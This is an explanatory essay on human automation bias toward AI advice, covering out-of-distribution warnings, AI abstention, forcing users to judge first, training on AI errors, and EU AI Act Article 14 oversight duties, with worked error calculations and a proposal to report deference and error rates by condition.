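Out-of-distribution detection examines the case instead of the AI's answer. The simplest version compares each feature of a case with its range in the training data. More complex versions measure how far the case as a whole is from the training examples, which can catch unusual combinations of ordinary values, such as a 25-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues studied how people respond to such flags. They expected people to correct an AI's predictions by similar amounts on familiar and unusual cases, although unusual cases need larger corrections. Suppose a model underestimates hospital stays by one day for most patients and by five days for the very old, who were rare in its training data. A manager who adds two days to every forecast adds one day too many for most patients and three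 too few for the very old.

In an online experiment, participants who saw a mixture of familiar and unusual cases ended up 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those who saw only one kind. The problem was that they varied their reliance on the AI too little between the two kinds of case, not that they relied on it too much everywhere.

In a second experiment, a warning on unusual cases reduced people's average distance from the best prediction by 35%. An endorsement, which marked familiar cases as familiar, reduced it by 28%, and both messages together reduced it by 49%. If the gap from the first experiment also applied here, people who saw both messages would still have been roughly 24% to 41% further from the best prediction than people who saw only one kind of case. In a third experiment, the messages also worked with cases only slightly outside the training range.

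These results are the most relevant to the link because the messages changed how people responded to a difference between conditions. Such messages could have helped with the young defendants in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, whose ages were outside the models' training data but gave participants no reason to feel uneasy. But a range check would probably have missed the false zeros in Allegheny County, since many families really have no record.

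False warnings are the main drawback. If a detector flags many cases that the AI handles well, people lose good advice on those cases and may start to ignore the flag, as some crews ignore terrain warnings. An endorsement, by contrast, would give people a reason not to check the AI's answer, which can be wrong even when the case closely resembles the training data.

### Withholding the advice

With abstention, the AI gives no advice when it is likely to be wrong. It may abstain because its confidence is low, the input is unusual or the person is predicted to do better alone. Swaroop and colleagues describe an example of the third approach by Noti and Chen (2022), who trained a program on earlier decisions about reoffending. The program showed the AI's recommendation only where the AI was more likely than the person to be right, and overall performance improved.

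When the AI abstains on flagged cases, people cannot follow its errors there, but they still make their own. To see how much this matters, suppose the hypothetical trainee and specialist from earlier each handle 10,000 cases, 8,000 routine and 2,000 difficult. When they disagree with the AI, they switch to its answer 60% of the time on routine cases and 85% on difficult ones, whether or not it is right. On difficult cases, the AI is wrong 30% of the time, the trainee alone 50% and the specialist alone 15%.

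With advice, the trainee's error rate on difficult cases is 50% − 0.85 × 20% = 33%, or 660 errors, compared with 1,000 without it. Routine cases add 560 errors for either person.

| | Total errors with advice on every case | Total errors with advice withheld on difficult cases | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee | 1,220 | 1,560 | +340 |
| Specialist | 1,115 | 860 | −255 |

For people who can't tell right advice from wrong, the general rule is

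change in errors = flagged cases × switching rate × AI advantage.

Withholding advice therefore helps the specialist, who outperforms the AI by 15 points on difficult cases, and harms the trainee, whom the AI outperforms by 20 points on those cases. An audit that counted only the AI errors people followed would show the same success for both.

Even if the flag caught only 70% of the difficult cases and wrongly flagged 10% of the routine ones, the specialist would make about 155 fewer errors than with advice on every case. But a specialist who is good at judging advice may be better off seeing it, even from a weaker AI. Suppose their errors are unrelated to the AI's, and on difficult cases they accept 60% of the AI's corrections and abandon only 10% of their own right answers when the AI is wrong. Advice would then cut their errors on those cases from 300 to 225.

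Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy in their experiment was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and send the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's prediction. Withholding the prediction would have worked almost as well.

#### What abstaining does to the advice that remains

People may also treat an AI's other advice differently once they have seen it abstain. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked 455 people to make eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Participants answered, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer. For 242 of them, the AI responded "No advice available" on two of the middle decisions, and the instructions explained that it gave advice when its input would be beneficial. The other 213 received advice every time. Everyone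 received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers recorded how often people switched to it.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their own financial skills highly (115) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant, though the fall among the less confident people was not significant on its own. That group was three times as large, so the two changes roughly cancel out over the whole sample, and an average would hide that the same design can make some users more receptive and possibly others less so. Wolczynski and colleagues link the rise among self-rated experts to mental effort, since these people had fewer recommendations to reconcile with their own views.

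The researchers chose at random when the AI would abstain, and its advice was always right, so accepting more of it was mostly good, except when the AI recommended swapping one good option for another. If the AI had made errors, the self-rated experts might have accepted more of those too. Swaroop and colleagues found something similar with their alien-medicine puzzles. Without a time limit, participants who saw an upfront recommendation on only some puzzles overrelied on it more than those who saw one on every puzzle. Under time pressure, this effect was not significant, perhaps because people were already overrelying.

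If a detector that withholds AI advice on difficult cases misses some of them, people may follow the remaining errors more readily, thinking the AI gives advice only when its confidence is high. An abstention also has to look different from an all-clear. Mammogram readers seem to have taken the absence of a mark as reassurance, and a blank space where advice usually appears could have the same effect.

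When a system withholds doubtful advice, the person has to decide what to do next. Air France flight 447 shows how badly a sudden handover can go when the crew and the machine lack the same information. In less urgent work, people may be able to pass the case on. In the film-question experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, people without a chatbot admitted ignorance far more often, so withholding doubtful advice could make people more willing to ask a colleague. That helps only if a colleague is available and knows more.

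### Asking for a judgement first

Another approach keeps the advice but makes people think before they accept it, using steps that designers call cognitive forcing functions. For instance, a program may hide its recommendation until the user has committed to an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and rules requiring doctors to consider an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

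Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Forcing functions reduced overreliance significantly more than simply explaining the AI's recommendations did. Most of the benefit went to people with a high "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking. But participants often found the most effective versions frustrating, complex or cumbersome.

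Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people making psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. They did particularly badly with people low in need for cognition. In another study it describes, people relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and less still when they saw the whole solution. Making people do more of the work is evidently not enough unless it helps them find the error.

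Requiring people to answer before they see the AI's advice can also lead them to underuse good advice. Swaroop and colleagues cite evidence that experts may pay less attention to a recommendation once they have spent time and effort reaching their own answer. Answering first also takes time, which is a problem because overreliance on upfront advice in their puzzles was highest when people were rushed.

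Designers might reduce this drawback by slowing down only some users. In the same puzzles, people's overreliance in the first half of a session predicted their overreliance in the second half. Those who tended not to overrely did better with a mixture of help than either unaided people or the AI alone, while the others did not. An exploratory analysis suggested that showing the advice after people had given a first answer could make those who overrelied more accurate. A workplace could measure this tendency during training, though none of these experiments tested a system that adapted to it.

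Requiring people to judge a case before they see the AI's answer probably does not weaken the link itself. It should protect people best when they have a firm view, and on unfamiliar cases they often don't. In the face-matching experiment, everyone answered before seeing the system's verdict, yet people who had guessed still switched about a third of the time, whether the verdict was right or wrong. Requiring a first judgement could therefore reduce reliance mostly in routine cases. People would follow fewer errors overall, but the gap in reliance between routine and unfamiliar cases would widen.

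#### Describing instead of recommending

The AI can also describe the situation and leave the decision to the person, much as a status display shows pilots where the ice is without recommending a response. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 other people, who decided whether to send medical or police help to someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI advice, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose police help more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the same kind of AI only flagged features of the case, their decisions remained unbiased.

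The task favoured this design because the participants' own decisions were free of the AI's bias. When people can easily disregard a description, they can keep to their own judgement, whether it is good or bad. The trainee, who is wrong on half of the difficult cases, would probably do worse by disregarding the description.

### Practising on the AI's mistakes

Training people before they use an AI at work could help them recognise its errors. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) asked 234 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. An AI that highlighted the words behind each verdict was right on eight reviews out of ten. Between two batches of ten reviews, 177 participants debugged the AI on eight more by correcting its highlights and marking its verdicts as right or wrong, and then learned how they had done. The other 57 judged the same eight reviews in the ordinary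 way, without feedback.

Debugging did not make people better at deciding when to rely on the AI. Among those who did it, accuracy fell from 67% to 63%, while accepting every AI verdict would have scored 80%. When they had been wrong and the AI right, they switched to its answer 30% of the time, down from 38%. When they had been right and the AI wrong, they kept their answer 61% of the time, down from 64%, though each batch contained only two reviews that the AI got wrong.

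He and colleagues think that seeing the AI's weaknesses early made people less willing to rely on it. The AI was wrong on half of the debugging reviews, compared with a fifth of the others, so the exercise made it look worse than it was. Accepted corrections fell most, from 43% to 29%, among people who saw its worst performances first. Participants also underrated the AI throughout, estimating that it was right on about 5.8 reviews in ten.

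The fall in accuracy was statistically significant, but the changes between batches did not differ significantly between the groups, including the one that did no debugging. Participants took an average of 51 minutes to complete a study expected to take 30, so tiredness may explain some of the decline.

The result doesn't rule out training. In the space-capsule studies, people who had seen the aid fail during practice checked its later diagnoses more, and they had readings that could expose a wrong one. Participants judging hotel reviews had no comparable way to check the AI. The debugging exercise also mixed errors with correct verdicts without teaching participants to recognise a kind of review on which the AI was usually wrong. To weaken the link, training needs to teach people where the AI fails. Practice with a realistic share of errors is less likely to put them off the rest of the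 AI's advice.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output automatically or too readily. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to supply them in a way that lets overseers keep this risk in mind. High-risk systems are those that could seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, and to disregard, override or reverse its output.

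None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, set the start date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, mostly standalone systems, and at 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by Annex I. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the delay gives standards bodies time to publish detailed ways of complying. Systems already on the market by those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

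Awareness is a modest goal because it doesn't reliably prevent errors. Skitka's students knew that their monitoring aid could fail, and the medical students in the prescribing experiment knew that alerts were sometimes wrong, but both groups still made errors because of them. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that by focusing on providers, the Act doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness duty will be hard to enforce. Context is especially important for the link between deference and accuracy. A software company can't control how many patients a night-shift doctor has to see, and the hospital, which can, may not know which patients the software handles poorly.

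Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can waive this in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate. The second check is more useful if the person doing it doesn't know the first person's verdict. But both people start from the system's match, and people who see the same AI suggestion tend to make the same mistakes, as the votes on GPT-5-mini's least confident questions showed.

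Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how often overseers follow the system, or whether they follow it more where it is wrong more often. A provider could meet the awareness duty with a good manual and a training session even if deference and error rates rose together.

### A proposal: report both rates by condition

Organisations that use AI advice could publish how often people follow the advice and how often the AI is wrong under each important condition, or at least give these rates to their overseers and regulators. The Act does not require this, and no experiment described above has tested the proposal as a whole. For the hypothetical specialist, the report might look like this.

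| | Routine cases | Difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases | 80% | 20% |
| AI error rate | 5% | 30% |
| Specialist's error rate without advice | 10% | 15% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right | 60% | 85% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong | 60% | 85% |

A manager could see from these figures that the specialist defers more where the AI has lost its advantage, and can't tell the AI's good advice from its bad. The manager could reasonably respond by withholding the AI's advice on difficult cases. For the trainee, the third row would be 10% and 50%, and withholding the advice would be a mistake.

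Some evidence suggests that telling people how accurate an AI is helps. Participants in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) tried to spot lies in transcripts from a game show. When they didn't know how accurate a poor AI adviser was, they did worse with it than they would have done alone, but they recovered once they learned its accuracy. A good adviser helped them whether or not they knew its accuracy. But the experiments by Lu and Yin suggest that an overall accuracy figure can mislead people about unfamiliar cases. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), Cabrera, Perer and Hong proposed showing users how an AI performs on particular subgroups of cases, which is closer to what an overseer needs.

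The report would depend on recorded first judgements and a random sample of cases with the advice hidden. Hiding the advice on 5% of cases would add about 29 errors per 10,000 cases for the trainee. It would add almost none for the specialist, who would make more errors on routine cases but fewer on difficult ones, by roughly the same amount. Where 29 more errors are too many, a second reader could check the sampled cases.

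An organisation could also break its results down by the wrong conditions. If it reported them by region or month, it might never see a problem that occurs only with blurred scans. The conditions that matter most may also be too rare for one hospital to measure. If a hospital sees 40 cases of a certain type a year and the AI gets 30% of them wrong, there are only about 12 errors to study. Hospitals could pool their records if they defined the condition the same way and used the same version of the model.
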